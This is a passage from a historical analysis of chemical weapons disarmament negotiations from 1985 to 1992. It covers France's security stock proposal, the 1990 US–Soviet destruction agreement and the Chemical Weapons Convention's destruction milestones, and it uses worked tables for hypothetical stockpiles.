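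The critics also said that security stocks would complicate verification. If every site is on a public list, inspectors who find chemical weapons anywhere else have found a violation. If the locations were kept in sealed envelopes, inspectors would have to open them to tell a legal store from an illegal one. Lorries carrying nerve agent shells at night might be evidence of cheating, or a state might be legally moving its security stock to a new site.

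Morel called the charge of spreading weapons "a complete misunderstanding". He said that no treaty could force sovereign states to join, and that more of them would do so if membership did not leave them exposed for ten years. Defending the proposal again in March 1988, he argued that a treaty that ignored the dangers of the transition would give countries that wanted chemical weapons an excellent excuse, whereas a security stock would oblige them to declare themselves and accept permanent inspection.

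This is a reasonable argument for a state that already had a small arsenal and might otherwise have stayed outside the treaty. It is much weaker for a state with no chemical weapons, which would have gained the right to build a nerve agent plant and train people to run it. Those people would still know how to make nerve agent in year eleven. Which effect was larger depended on how many states there were of each kind, which nobody in Geneva knew.

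Some observers suspected that France was really protecting an arsenal of its own, or one it planned to build. Parliament had passed a defence plan for 1987–92 that included a chemical weapons capability. Morel had also ended his speech by quoting the prime minister's promise that, once the weapons had verifiably disappeared, "we will be the first to destroy our own". Fifteen months later the president said that France had no chemical weapons.

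France kept arguing for security stocks for some time. Torok's *Preventing Chemical Warfare* (1988) reports that Morel made the case again at a UN forum in October 1987. In April 1988 France submitted amendments to put the stocks into the treaty (listed in Conference on Disarmament, 1988). The Soviet Union responded on 12 September with a three-page critique, *Assessment of the proposal by France concerning "security stocks"* (USSR, 1988).

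President François Mitterrand withdrew the proposal in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 29 September 1988. Bernauer attributes the decision to the overwhelmingly negative reaction and a review of French policy. Mitterrand said that France was ready to give up any possibility of producing chemical weapons as soon as the convention entered into force, and that inspectors should have access to all plants and stockpiles until they were destroyed. France could still build an arsenal before the convention took effect, and Mitterrand later said that it would not deny itself any type of weapon that other powers had. France also continued to oppose the early declaration of storage sites.

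### Bringing the largest holders down first

Morel mentioned two other ways to protect small holders but rejected both. The United States and the Soviet Union could cut their stockpiles under a separate agreement before the convention entered into force, or the first half of the ten years could apply to those two countries alone. Morel said that both options would delay the convention when chemical weapons were in danger of becoming commonplace.

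In March 1988, two of France's allies, the Federal Republic of Germany and Italy, took up the second option. In *The order of destruction of chemical weapons* (1988), they called undiminished security the basic yardstick for judging any schedule and proposed a two-phase plan. The plan would not have delayed the convention, because all states would have to stop production immediately and open their storage sites and production plants to inspectors. Only the duty to destroy weapons would start later for small holders.

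In the first phase, which would last five years, only the states with the largest stockpiles would destroy weapons, and they would all come down to the same level. The plan calculated the amount that each of them had to destroy per year as:

X = (A₁ − A₂) ÷ 5

Here A₁ is the state's declared stockpile and A₂ is the common level. With a common level of 1,000 tonnes, the largest state in the example destroys 7,800 tonnes a year and the middle one destroys 5,800. The small holder destroys nothing in this phase.

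At the end of year five, the parties would hold a special session to review the results and their experience so far. In the second phase, every possessor state would divide its remaining stockpile into five equal parts and destroy one a year. In the example, all three states start this phase with 1,000 tonnes and destroy 200 tonnes a year until they reach zero together.

Bernauer adds that the review could not change the timing or extend the period. This is the main difference from the French plan of 1985. If the largest holder still had 10,000 tonnes too many at the review, the small holder would have to start destroying its weapons the next year anyway. Under the French rule, it could have waited. The West German and Italian plan gave more assurance that destruction would end on time, but less protection to a small holder if the large ones failed to destroy their weapons on schedule.

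The two governments left blanks for the common level and for the size of stockpile that made a state a large holder, and the plan's effect depended heavily on both numbers. The plan levels the large stockpiles with one another, but it levels them with the small ones only if the common level is low enough. If the common level were 5,000 tonnes, the two large states would be level with each other after five years but would still have five times as much as the small one. Every state then destroys a fifth of its remainder each year, so that ratio would last until the end.

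A badly chosen threshold could also create a new imbalance. If only states with more than 10,000 tonnes counted as large, and the common level were 1,000 tonnes, a state with 9,000 tonnes could keep all of it for five years. It would then have nine times as much as either of the two states that had started with the most. The simplest way to avoid this is to set the threshold at the common level, so that every state above that level has to come down to it.

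The United States and the Soviet Union did not support the plan and preferred to level stockpiles in the eighth year. Bernauer does not give their reasons, but the pace was probably one of them. The plan required the largest state in the example to destroy 7,800 tonnes a year, compared with 4,444 under the schedule of annual ninths. If that state used the full year allowed for preparation, it would have to destroy 9,750 tonnes a year over the remaining four years. In 1988 neither superpower was operating a full-scale destruction plant.

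### The schedules compared

The table shows how much the three invented states would have left under each schedule, in agent tonnes, with the largest holder first. The plans mostly left the common level open, so the table uses 1,000 tonnes throughout, including for the security stock. It also assumes equal annual cuts up to the date of levelling. The two plans that level stockpiles in five years start at once, and the others start after one year. The table omits the option of destroying the most dangerous weapons first, because its effect depends on what each stockpile contains.

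| Schedule | After 5 years | After 8 years | After 9 years | Largest holder's first annual cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quantities | 22,222 / 12,222 / 0 | 8,889 / 0 / 0 | 4,444 / 0 / 0 | 4,444 |
| One ninth a year | 22,222 / 16,667 / 556 | 8,889 / 6,667 / 222 | 4,444 / 3,333 / 111 | 4,444 |
| Common ceiling in year nine | 20,500 / 15,500 / 1,000 | 5,875 / 4,625 / 1,000 | 1,000 each | 4,875 |
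| Common ceiling in year eight | 17,714 / 13,429 / 1,000 | 1,000 each | 500 each | 5,571 |
| French security stock (1987) | 17,714 / 13,429 / 1,000 | 1,000 each | 500 each | 5,571 |
| French stages (1985), if nobody is late | 1,000 each | 1,000 each | 500 each | 7,800 |
| West German and Italian plan (1988) | 1,000 each | 400 each | 200 each | 7,800 |

The French security stock and the eighth-year ceiling use the same figures, so for states that already have at least 1,000 tonnes, they differ only in the security stock's secret sites and production plant. States with smaller stockpiles or none could build up to 1,000 tonnes under the French proposal but could build nothing under a ceiling. A ceiling therefore gave states with small stockpiles most of the protection that France wanted without encouraging other states to arm. This may help to explain why levelling out gained wide support in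 the same year that the security stock failed.

Undiminished security requires only that the small holder be no worse off than when it joined, not that it have parity. None of the schedules gives it parity in the early years, and even under the West German and Italian plan the largest state still has 8,800 tonnes after four years. With an early or late ceiling, the small holder keeps its 1,000 tonnes while its rivals' stockpiles shrink, so its position improves every year. The ratio stays at forty to one throughout under annual ninths, and the small holder's own arsenal soon becomes too small to use.

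A ceiling is worse than the annual ninths for neighbours of the small holder that have no chemical weapons. Under the annual ninths, the small holder's arsenal falls to 556 tonnes after five years. Under a ceiling of 1,000 tonnes, it does not shrink until the ceiling starts to fall. A schedule that protects a small holder against a superpower therefore makes these neighbours wait longer for its arsenal to shrink. International seals and inspections at the storage sites would have reduced the danger, but the weapons would still have been there if the treaty collapsed.

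The plans that favoured small holders most also required the largest holders to destroy weapons fastest, and for years neither superpower took a clear position on the order of destruction. The Soviet Union's basic provisions for a treaty, submitted in 1982, did not address it. The American draft treaty of 1984 referred to a timetable in its annex, but the annex did not contain one. Bernauer blames the lack of clear positions for the virtual standstill in talks on the subject. Other delegations could propose formulas, but they could not fill in the numbers until the two largest holders said how much they were willing to destroy, and how soon.

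## The 1990 US–Soviet agreement: the largest holders go first

Between September 1989 and June 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union, the two largest holders of chemical weapons, agreed in bilateral talks outside the Conference on Disarmament to cut their stockpiles to an equal level without waiting for the Convention. They planned to make the cuts while the Geneva talks continued, which addressed Morel's objection that such cuts would delay the Convention.

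Such a deal was attractive to a state with a small stockpile because the largest holders would make cuts before it had to destroy anything. If the two large states in the earlier example each came down to 5,000 agent tonnes, they would each have five times as much as the holder of 1,000 tonnes, whereas the largest originally had forty times as much. A multilateral schedule would then be easier to draft because the stockpiles it had to level would be closer in size. The West German and Italian plan had a similar aim, but it needed the consent of the whole Conference, while a bilateral deal needed only that of two governments.

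### The data exchange and the American offer

Two governments can hardly agree to cut to an equal level unless each knows roughly what the other has. On 23 September 1989 the US secretary of state, James Baker, and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, signed a memorandum at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, on exchanging data and trying out inspections. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1990) contains the texts of both the memorandum and the later agreement.

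In the first phase, due by the end of 1989, each side would tell the other the total weight of its chemical weapons in agent tonnes, which chemicals it had, how much of each was in munitions, and where it stored, made and destroyed them. The two sides would then visit some of these sites and two ordinary chemical factories. The second phase would take place at least four months before the negotiators initialled the Convention. Each side would hand over a detailed inventory for every storage site, which the other could check by inspecting up to five declared sites and making up to five challenge inspections. Each side could make five more challenge inspections while the two legislatures were considering the Convention.

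The memorandum dealt with Morel's complaint about joining the Convention without knowing what others had, but only for the two governments that signed it. Each promised not to release the other's data without consent, so France and all other states still depended on what the United States and the Soviet Union chose to publish.

Two days after the signing, President George Bush made a public offer in his *Address to the 44th Session of the United Nations General Assembly* (1989). The United States would destroy more than 80 per cent of its stockpile while the treaty talks continued, if the Soviet Union cut its stockpile to the same level and the two countries agreed on inspections. It would destroy 98 per cent in the first eight years of the treaty, provided the Soviet Union joined. It would destroy the last 2 per cent within ten years, but only once every country capable of making chemical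 weapons had signed.

The first part of the offer required more of the Soviet Union, which would have to destroy a larger share of its larger stockpile to reach an equal level. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Bush Challenges Soviets to Cut Chemical Arms by 80%* reported that Shevardnadze had "a positive view" of the plan but wanted to study it further. The *Christian Science Monitor* article *Bush Challenges USSR on Chemical Arms* suggested that the offer could revive the stagnant talks in Geneva.

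The main Soviet gain in the bargaining that followed was an end to American production. Johan Molander, deputy head of Sweden's delegation in Geneva, described the first American position in the December 1990 issue of the *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin*, which opens with Cooper's *Inspections on Request* (1990). In the autumn of 1989 the United States still claimed the right to go on making binary weapons after the Convention entered into force, up to 2 per cent of its current stockpile. Like France's security stock, this would have allowed new production. According to Molander, pressure from Congress, industry and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, led the administration to give up the binary programme. It kept the rest of the policy, so the 2 per cent would now come from existing weapons.

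Peter Herby, who followed the talks for the Quakers, describes the final trade in a chapter of Zanders's *The 2nd Gulf War and the CBW Threat* (1995). The Soviet Union agreed to co-sponsor the American proposals, including the retained 2 per cent, and the United States agreed to permanently stop producing chemical weapons.

### Half by 1999, then a common ceiling

The two countries signed the agreement in Washington on 1 June 1990. Article III required both to stop producing chemical weapons when the agreement entered into force. Officially, this changed little for Moscow, since Gorbachev had announced in 1987 that Soviet production had ended (Blackwood, *Arsenic and Old Weapons*, 1999).

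Article IV set the timetable. Each party had to start destroying its weapons by the end of 1992 and destroy at least 50 per cent of its declared stockpile by the end of 1999. By the end of 2002 it could have no more than 5,000 agent tonnes left. (The agreement uses the word "tons" but defines them as metric.)

The best figures for the two stockpiles at the time are in *Arms Control* (1994), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. GAO put the American stockpile at about 31,000 tons of agent and the Russian one at 40,000 metric tons, the total Moscow declared in December 1989 and again in October 1993. It did not specify which kind of ton it used for the American figure. If it meant short tons, the United States had about 28,000 metric tons, and the first two American figures in the table are about a tenth too high.

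| Date | Rule | United States, agent tonnes | Soviet Union, agent tonnes | Soviet stockpile as a multiple of the American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Declared stockpile | 31,000 | 40,000 | 1.29 |
| End of 1999 | At least half destroyed | 15,500 | 20,000 | 1.29 |
| End of 2002 | No more than 5,000 tonnes left | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 |
| End of the Convention's eighth year | No more than 500 tonnes left | 500 | 500 | 1 |

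The agreement combined two of the rules that delegations had been debating in Geneva. Both countries had to cut their stocks by equal proportions until 1999. After that, the common ceiling applied, and all the levelling had to happen in three years. The ceiling meant a cut of 84 per cent for the United States and 87.5 per cent for the Soviet Union, so it expressed Bush's "more than 80 percent" as a round number of tonnes.

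A state that did only the minimum would have to destroy its weapons much faster at the end. The Soviet Union could meet the minimum by destroying 2,857 tonnes a year for the first seven years, but would then need to destroy 5,000 a year. For the United States, the required rate rose from 2,214 to 3,500 tonnes a year. The slower start made sense for countries that had yet to build most of their plants. But a party could meet every requirement until 1999 and only then prove unable to do the larger part of the levelling.

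The agreement counted only agent tonnes and did not divide the weapons into categories, so each party could destroy its least useful weapons first. In August 1990, senior Soviet officers said that 10,000 of the Soviet Union's 40,000 tonnes dated from before or during the Second World War and had no value as weapons, according to the news chronology in the *Bulletin*. Destroying that old stock would have met half of the Soviet requirement for 1999. The country's last 5,000 tonnes could have been entirely nerve agent.

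The agreement also required each party to destroy every shell or container that it emptied. By the end of 2002, the capacity of a party's other empty munitions could not exceed the volume of the agent it still had in bulk. It could therefore keep enough shells to load its remaining agent, but no spare ones for agent it might make later. Each party was also limited to eight storage sites by the same date. GAO counted nine American sites and seven Russian ones, so only the United States would have had to close one.

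Each party also had to send the other a plan every November for the coming year's destruction and a report every April on the previous year's. A party that could not reach a rate of 1,000 tonnes a year during 1995, or could not destroy 1,000 tonnes in any later year, had to give notice as early as possible. This threshold was far below the pace the timetable required. A party that destroyed exactly 1,000 tonnes a year from 1995 to 2002 would have eliminated only 8,000 tonnes, leaving the United States with 23,000 and the Soviet Union with 32,000. A party could therefore be years behind schedule without having to give notice, unless its programme had barely started.

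Under Article V, each country's inspectors would be continuously present at every one of the other's destruction plants, with instruments running all the time. Both the percentage and the ceiling depended on an accurate count of what went into the plants, and occasional visits would have left gaps in that count. Inspectors could also visit storage sites once a year and check that former production plants were idle. No international body was involved, and each government would judge for itself whether the other was complying. The two sides promised to work to complete a separate document with the detailed procedures by 31 December 1990. They signed the agreement before settling how to verify it, which Molander saw as a sign of mutual confidence.

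### When one party falls behind

Under Article IV(10), if problems will prevent a party from destroying its weapons fast enough, it must immediately notify the other party and explain the problems in full. The two must then consult on how to solve them. In the meantime, the other party does not have to destroy its weapons "at a more rapid rate than the Party that has experienced such problems".

Article IV(10) protected a party that kept to the timetable from disarming alone. If the Soviet Union had opened no plants while the United States stayed on schedule, the Soviet Union would still have had 40,000 tonnes at the end of 2002 and the United States 5,000. The Soviet lead would have grown from about 30 per cent to eight to one. The clause allowed the United States to stop as soon as it was clear that the Soviet programme had stopped. Unlike France's 1985 plan, it allowed a state to slow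 down at any time, without first finishing a stage.

The same clause let a delay on one side hold up both programmes. If Soviet plants managed only 500 tonnes a year, the United States would not have had to destroy more than 500 either. After ten years the Soviet Union would have had 35,000 tonnes left and the United States 26,000, with the United States in full compliance. The agreement set no limit on the length of a delay, no penalty for it and no test of whether the problems were genuine. A government that regretted signing could have preserved most of both arsenals by failing to build a plant. Apart from consultation, the other side's only remedy was to withdraw on six months' notice, which would also have ended the inspections and the ban on production.

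The clause has a less obvious weakness if the smaller holder is in difficulty. Levelling requires the larger holder to destroy more tonnes a year than the smaller one, but Article IV(10) releases it from doing so. Suppose the United States manages only 2,000 tonnes a year for ten years and the Soviet Union matches that rate. The United States then has 11,000 tonnes left and the Soviet Union 20,000. The gap is still 9,000 tonnes, and the ratio of the Soviet stockpile to the American one has risen from 1.29 to 1.82. The agreement does not define "rate", but the paragraph on giving notice measures it in tonnes a year. If it meant a percentage of the original stockpile, the ratio would stay at 1.29, and the stockpiles still would not level.

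The drafters could have avoided this by comparing how much each party had left instead of how fast it was destroying its weapons. If neither party had to go below the other's current stockpile, the Soviet Union in this example would have had to come down to 11,000 tonnes. But the United States could then have waited until the Soviet stockpile fell to 31,000 tonnes before destroying anything, and Moscow might well have refused to destroy the first 9,000 tonnes alone.

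Article IV(10) limited only what the agreement could require, so either country could destroy its weapons faster if it wished. Congress had already given up much of the protection that American negotiators obtained, by ordering the army to destroy its older weapons whatever the Soviet Union did. According to GAO, the United States began destroying weapons on Johnston Atoll in July 1990, and by early 1994 Russia had not reported destroying any of its declared stockpile.

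### The last 500 tonnes

Article VI linked the agreement to the Convention. By the end of the Convention's eighth year, each country could have no more than 500 tonnes of agent. That was 98 to 99 per cent below either country's declared stockpile, so it turned the second part of Bush's offer into a limit on both countries.

The White House (1990) described this as an acceleration in a fact sheet released on the day of the signing, and it might have been a steep one. If the Convention had entered into force on 13 January 1995, the earliest possible date, its eighth year would have ended less than two weeks after the bilateral deadline for reaching 5,000 tonnes. The lower ceiling would in practice have replaced the higher one. If the Soviet Union had destroyed only half its stockpile by the end of 1999, it would then have had to destroy 19,500 tonnes in three years, or 6,500 a year.

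The 500-tonne ceiling was better for a small holder than anything France had proposed, because it would have left each of the two largest holders with at most half as much as the French security stock.

The trouble lay in what came next. The two governments undertook to propose that the Convention's parties hold a special conference at the end of the eighth year. It would decide whether enough states had joined for the parties to destroy all their remaining weapons in the last two years. An agreed statement attached to the agreement set out the voting rule. A decision to go ahead would need a majority of the parties attending, and that majority had to include every attending state that had done three things:

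- declared in writing to the Conference on Disarmament, before 31 December 1991, that it possessed chemical weapons;
- signed the Convention within 30 days of its opening for signature;
- become a party within a year of its entry into force.

Each state that met these conditions and attended would therefore have a veto. If 99 of 100 attending states voted to destroy the remaining weapons, the United States could block the decision by voting against it. A deadlocked conference would also leave the weapons in place, because eliminating them required a positive vote. Neither the agreement nor the attached statement provided for a second vote or a later deadline.

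Washington wanted the condition because a ban would be of limited value if states with chemical weapons stayed outside it. Parties that had destroyed all their chemical weapons would face states that still had them. The prospect of a veto might also persuade secret possessors to declare their weapons before the end of 1991. But the condition rewarded them for having the weapons, and a state that had never made any could not earn a veto.

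### The reaction in Geneva

The bilateral agreement quickly helped the multilateral talks on the order of destruction. The timetable in the draft Convention was blank in February 1989 and complete by August 1990. Molander attributed this to the "successful multilateralization" of the June agreement, which drew on the Conference's work under a Swedish chairman in 1987. The two largest holders had finally named figures they could accept, and the other delegations could build a schedule around them. Lohs, Lundin and Stock, in *The Destruction of Chemical Weapons and Chemical Warfare Agents*, called the agreement a clear signal that it was time to conclude the Convention.

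The special conference had the opposite effect. Martin Lancaster, a member of the US House of Representatives, visited the negotiators early in 1990 and reported in March that the ambassadors considered the retained 2 per cent the major stumbling block. The two powers presented their joint proposal in June. In a statement that Herby quotes, the neutral and non-aligned states objected that it would "give rights to States based on the possession of chemical weapons". They also complained that it postponed the decision to eliminate the weapons and left the Convention's legal scope uncertain. Molander reported an indignant outcry from the non-aligned states and "sullen, silent despair among most allies".

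India argued on 21 August that the plan would discourage states from joining because they would not know whether the Convention would ever be fully carried out. If anyone had to judge whether membership was sufficient, India said, all the parties should do it together, as equals, when the Convention entered into force. Critics also feared that other governments would copy the United States. If a country as strong as the United States in conventional and nuclear forces still thought it needed 2 per cent of its chemical stockpile, weaker countries might conclude that they needed at least as much.

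These objections were stronger than the case for the condition. A government deciding whether to join would have had to immediately accept inspections and controls on its chemical industry, in return for a promise of total disarmament that either superpower could cancel eight years later. If it stayed out for that reason, it would have helped create the shortage of members that justified keeping the weapons.

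Molander suggested keeping the review but removing the veto. It would begin in the sixth year, when the parties would know how destruction was going and which states had stayed out. They would decide by consensus if possible and otherwise by a qualified majority. They could also use the review to extend the destruction period if the plants were late, which Molander already thought likely.

The United States dropped the condition on 13 May 1991. In his *Statement on Chemical Weapons* (1991), Bush committed the country "unconditionally" to destroying all its stocks within ten years of the Convention's entry into force. He also gave up the right to retaliate with chemical weapons once the Convention was in force, and proposed that parties refuse to trade with non-members in materials related to chemical weapons. Members' disarmament would no longer depend on the states that stayed out, which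 would instead face pressure to join.

Bush said that the Gulf War had reinforced his belief in a ban, but he did not explain why he no longer needed the retained stock. Herby infers that the war had shown the American arsenal to be superfluous, while acknowledging that no official gave this as the reason. Iraq had chemical weapons and had used them against Iran, yet in August 1990 the defense secretary, Dick Cheney, said he could not conceive of a situation in which the United States would want to use its own. In January 1991 the White House chief of staff denied that there was a policy of chemical retaliation in the Gulf. If the United States did not need these weapons against Iraq, it was unlikely to need 500 tonnes of them against any other state that stayed outside the Convention. The deadlock in Geneva probably also contributed to Bush's decision, since he presented the changes as a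 way to speed up the talks.

Five weeks later, the Conference on Disarmament instructed its committee to reach final agreement in 1992. Over the summer the negotiators removed the dissenting footnotes from the draft, which now set a continuous ten-year destruction period with no vote in the eighth year.

### Why the agreement never entered into force

The bilateral agreement never entered into force. Both legislatures had to approve it before the two governments could exchange the required instruments of acceptance. In March 1994 GAO reported that the two countries had neither finalised nor ratified it. By then Russia had taken over the Soviet Union's arms control obligations and its entire declared stockpile.

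The inspection document held up the agreement from the start. The two sides negotiated it throughout the second half of 1990 but missed the end-of-December deadline. In March 1993 their negotiators agreed on verification procedures and on how to convert former chemical weapons plants to civilian use so that the plants could no longer make weapons. The Russian government then rejected the deal because it wanted more freedom in converting the plants. The two sides were still negotiating a year later, and the document never took effect.

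The Wyoming memorandum was somewhat more successful. The two countries completed its first phase in early 1991, after three visits each. The second phase stalled because Russia objected to the number of inspections, and the two countries signed a final plan for it only on 14 January 1994. The detailed figures for that phase were supposed to be available before anyone initialled the Convention, but by then the Convention had been open for signature for a year.

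Even with an agreed inspection document, Russia could not have kept to the timetable. In 1986 the Soviet government had built a destruction plant at Chapayevsk, designed to process 350 tonnes of nerve agent a year. It kept the project secret from people living nearby until construction was nearly complete. According to Blackwood, residents responded with rallies, pickets and petitions, and in 1989 the government agreed not to use the plant for destroying weapons. At its design rate, the plant would have needed 57 years to destroy half the stockpile. Without the plant, Russia had only a mobile unit for damaged munitions, and it missed the starting date of December 1992.

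Russia was also short of money. GAO reported a Russian estimate that the whole programme would cost 5 to 6 billion dollars, and Russian officials wanted at least 1 billion of that from abroad. The United States had pledged 55 million dollars but had committed or spent only 2.7 million by the end of 1993. It would not release most of the money until the two sides had a plan for exchanging detailed data, so the dispute over inspections delayed the aid Russia needed to start destroying its weapons.

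The Heritage Foundation, in *The Chemical Weapons Convention: A Bad Deal for America*, also attributed the failure to the political collapse of the Soviet Union and to both sides' knowledge that the Convention would bring extensive inspections and a complete ban. Heritage opposed the Convention, but its explanation is plausible for the period after 1992, when a finished treaty made a bilateral one much less urgent. It is less convincing for the missed deadline of December 1990, when Molander was still warning that the Geneva talks might fail.

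Production was the only area where events were largely consistent with the agreement even though it was not in force. The US administration withdrew its request for 1991 funds to make binary weapons, and Congress authorised none. There was more doubt about Russia. GAO reported American concern that Russia was developing new binary weapons, but noted that this would not violate Russia's obligations, since neither the bilateral agreement nor the Convention was yet in force.

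When the US Senate debated the Convention in 1997, a proposed condition revived the idea that one side should wait for the other. It would have barred the United States from ratifying until Russia had ratified and complied with the 1990 agreement, among other things. The United States ratified without that condition in April, and Russia ratified later that year.

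## The schedule the Convention adopted

Early in 1992 the draft Convention still contained a rule that would have levelled stockpiles. Under the rolling text that the Conference on Disarmament issued on 20 January, a possessor state had one year to start destroying its Category 1 weapons, the class that includes nerve agents and mustard. It then had to destroy them in equal annual amounts until the end of year eight. By then it could have no more than 500 tonnes or 20 per cent of its declared stockpile left, whichever was less. It had to destroy the rest in equal parts in years nine and ten.

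The United States and the Soviet Union had accepted the same 500-tonne limit for themselves in June 1990. The Convention added the 20 per cent limit, which applied to any state that declared less than 2,500 tonnes. Under the 500-tonne limit alone, a state with 400 tonnes could have kept all of them for eight years, but the 20 per cent limit required it to come down to 80.

Of the three invented states, the two with 40,000 and 30,000 agent tonnes would each have come down to 500 tonnes, and the one with 1,000 would have come down to 200. The largest stockpile would have gone from forty times the smallest to two and a half times. The small state would have done worse than under a plain ceiling, since 200 tonnes is well below the 500 to 1,000 that Morel, the French ambassador, seems to have considered the smallest useful arsenal. But the other two states would have been at the bottom of that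 range.

The January text used the phrase "levelling out" twice, first in the guidelines that became paragraph 15 and again in the rule itself, which began "Taking into account the principle of levelling out". The wording of the rule showed that, in practice, the principle meant no state would have more than 500 tonnes two years before the end of the destruction period.

### Russia's warning

On 12 February 1992, three weeks after that draft, the Russian foreign minister told the Conference that his country would have serious problems meeting the ten-year deadline and would find it very difficult to ratify the Convention as it stood. In the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), the chairman of the chemical weapons committee, the German ambassador Adolf Ritter von Wagner, explained that the committee could not ignore the problem, because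 Russia was one of the two major possessors. It also could not simply lengthen the period for everyone, because other states' security depended on the deadline.

The delegations had few facts to work with. When von Wagner issued the note on 26 June, the Russian authorities had not yet answered the list of questions he had sent them. The committee nevertheless accepted that the problem was real. Delegates from France, Iran and Argentina led the search for a solution, and the Americans and Russians held talks of their own. Two days after the Russian speech, the United States submitted papers on its own destruction work in Colorado and on Johnston Atoll. The committee's final report to the Conference on Disarmament lists these papers.

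The compromise appeared on 22 June in the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992). It kept the ten-year period but replaced equal annual amounts with a later start and a slow pace that increased in the later years. According to the chairman's note, a major part of Russia's difficulty was starting early enough. The new draft also replaced limits on how much a state could have left with percentages that it must have destroyed by each date.

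Von Wagner conceded that the negotiators had set these percentages with "too little detailed knowledge" of Russia's problems, so the draft also let a party apply for more time. Russia proposed amendments on 27 July and von Wagner issued another revision on 10 August, but the treaty kept the June draft's percentages.

This redrafting removed the ceiling, and the note gives no reason. Its pages on destruction discuss the pace at length but mention neither the 500 tonnes nor levelling out. The ceiling was probably dropped because the new percentages would have made it too hard to meet. They allow the largest invented state to have 22,000 tonnes left at the end of year seven, so it would have to destroy 21,500 tonnes in the next year to reach 500. Even with the ceiling moved to the end of year nine, it would have to destroy 10,750 tonnes a year, nearly twice the steady rate of 5,643 that the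 January draft required.

A higher limit would have fitted the new pace better. If the limit had been 5,000 tonnes at the end of year nine, the largest state would have needed to destroy 8,500 tonnes a year in years eight and nine. That would have required about a sixth more capacity than the average of 7,333 tonnes a year it needs anyway to finish on time. The two large holders would then have started the last year with equal stockpiles, each still about nine times as large as the small holder's.

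The June draft contained another safeguard that the final treaty lacks. If the Executive Council approved a slower schedule for one party, the other possessor states apparently did not have to destroy their weapons any faster than that party. Article IV(10) of the 1990 agreement had the same purpose and the same drawback, that one late programme could delay all the others. Under the treaty, a state must meet its own percentages however far behind its rivals are.

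### The milestones

Paragraph 17 of Part IV(A) of the Verification Annex sets four deadlines for destroying Category 1 chemical weapons, counted from the Convention's entry into force. The last column shows how fast the largest invented state must destroy its weapons in each phase if it does only the minimum and starts at the end of year two, the latest date allowed.

| Phase | Deadline | Minimum destroyed | Tonnes a year from a stockpile of 40,000 |
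|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | End of year 3 (29 April 2000) | 1 per cent | 400 |
| 2 | End of year 5 (29 April 2002) | 20 per cent | 3,800 |
| 3 | End of year 7 (29 April 2004) | 45 per cent | 5,000 |
| 4 | End of year 10 (29 April 2007) | 100 per cent | 7,333 |

The treaty does not explain why it has these milestones, but their size makes their purposes fairly clear. The first shows that a plant works. A state must finish testing its first destruction plant by the end of year two and then destroy 1 per cent of its stockpile within another year. This has no effect on the military balance, since the state with the largest stockpile still has 39,600 tonnes. But both its rivals and its own engineers learn that the plant can handle live agent with inspectors present. This serves two of the considerations in paragraph 15, early confidence-building and gradual experience.

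Weapons destroyed before the Convention entered into force do not count towards the 1 per cent, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. The United States had been destroying weapons on Johnston Atoll since 1990 and got no credit for that earlier work. The restriction makes sense if the milestone is meant to test whether a state has a working plant, because earlier destruction could have taken place at a plant that had since closed.

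To reach the second milestone, the largest state has to go from 1 to 20 per cent in two years. This means working more than nine times as fast as in the first phase, which requires industrial operation rather than a pilot plant.

The 45 per cent milestone is a weak last check before the final deadline. If the largest state destroys 5,000 tonnes a year in years six and seven, it meets the milestone exactly, but at that rate it still has 7,000 tonnes left when the ten years end. A state can therefore meet every intermediate deadline with plants much too small to destroy its stockpile on time. The Convention could have provided an earlier warning by requiring proof of capacity at year seven as well as a percentage.

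Category 2 and 3 weapons have a simpler timetable. A state must start destroying them within one year, destroy equal amounts each year and finish by the end of year five. A state that uses the whole first year to prepare destroys a quarter of its stock in each of the remaining four years. For 800 tonnes of phosgene, that is 200 tonnes a year. According to the American analysis, these weapons are technically easier to destroy.

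As a result, states destroy the less dangerous weapons first, which is the opposite of what China had wanted. The early deadline for Category 3 is still useful, because the category includes empty shells and spray tanks. A state that keeps all its nerve agent in bulk tanks may still have 80 per cent of it at the end of year five, but by then it must have destroyed all the empty munitions it declared. To use the agent, it would have to make new munitions or have hidden some. A state with the same agent already in shells would not face this obstacle, because filled shells belong to Category 1.

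All the percentages are minimums, so a state may destroy its weapons faster. It may also choose which weapons to destroy first within a category, because paragraph 17 does not prescribe an order. Its general plan must list the types it intends to destroy each year, so the other parties can see the order it has chosen. This freedom helps a state with a mixed stockpile, which can reach 45 per cent by destroying only mustard if it has enough, while a small holder whose 1,000 tonnes are all nerve agent has to destroy 450 tonnes of nerve agent by the same deadline.

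### Do the percentages level anything?

The next table compares the most each invented state could still hold under the January 1992 draft and under the Convention, with the largest holder first. The figures for the January draft rest on the assumption that destruction starts at the end of year one.

| End of year | January 1992 draft | Convention |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28,714 / 21,571 / 771 | 39,600 / 29,700 / 990 |
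| 5 | 17,429 / 13,143 / 543 | 32,000 / 24,000 / 800 |
| 7 | 6,143 / 4,714 / 314 | 22,000 / 16,500 / 550 |
| 8 | 500 / 500 / 200 | 22,000 / 16,500 / 550 |
| 9 | 250 / 250 / 100 | 22,000 / 16,500 / 550 |
| 10 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

Under the Convention, the gap between the largest and smallest stockpiles shrinks from 39,000 tonnes at the start to 21,450 at the end of year seven. The largest holder may still have forty times as much as the smallest at every milestone, as it would under annual ninths, because every holder must destroy the same proportion of its stockpile. The schedule leaves more of the destruction to the later years.

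The January draft would not have levelled stockpiles early either. At the end of year seven, the largest holder would still have had almost twenty times as much as the smallest. Most of the levelling would have come in year eight, but that was still two years before the end of the schedule, and the amounts left would have been small.

The slow start does have one advantage for the small holder. If 500 tonnes is the smallest useful arsenal, this state can keep one until after year seven under the Convention, but would have lost it during year six under the January draft. A government that cared only about the size of its own deterrent might therefore have preferred the final text, but not one that compared itself with its rivals, because the largest of them may have 22,000 tonnes at the end of year seven instead of 6,143 under the draft.

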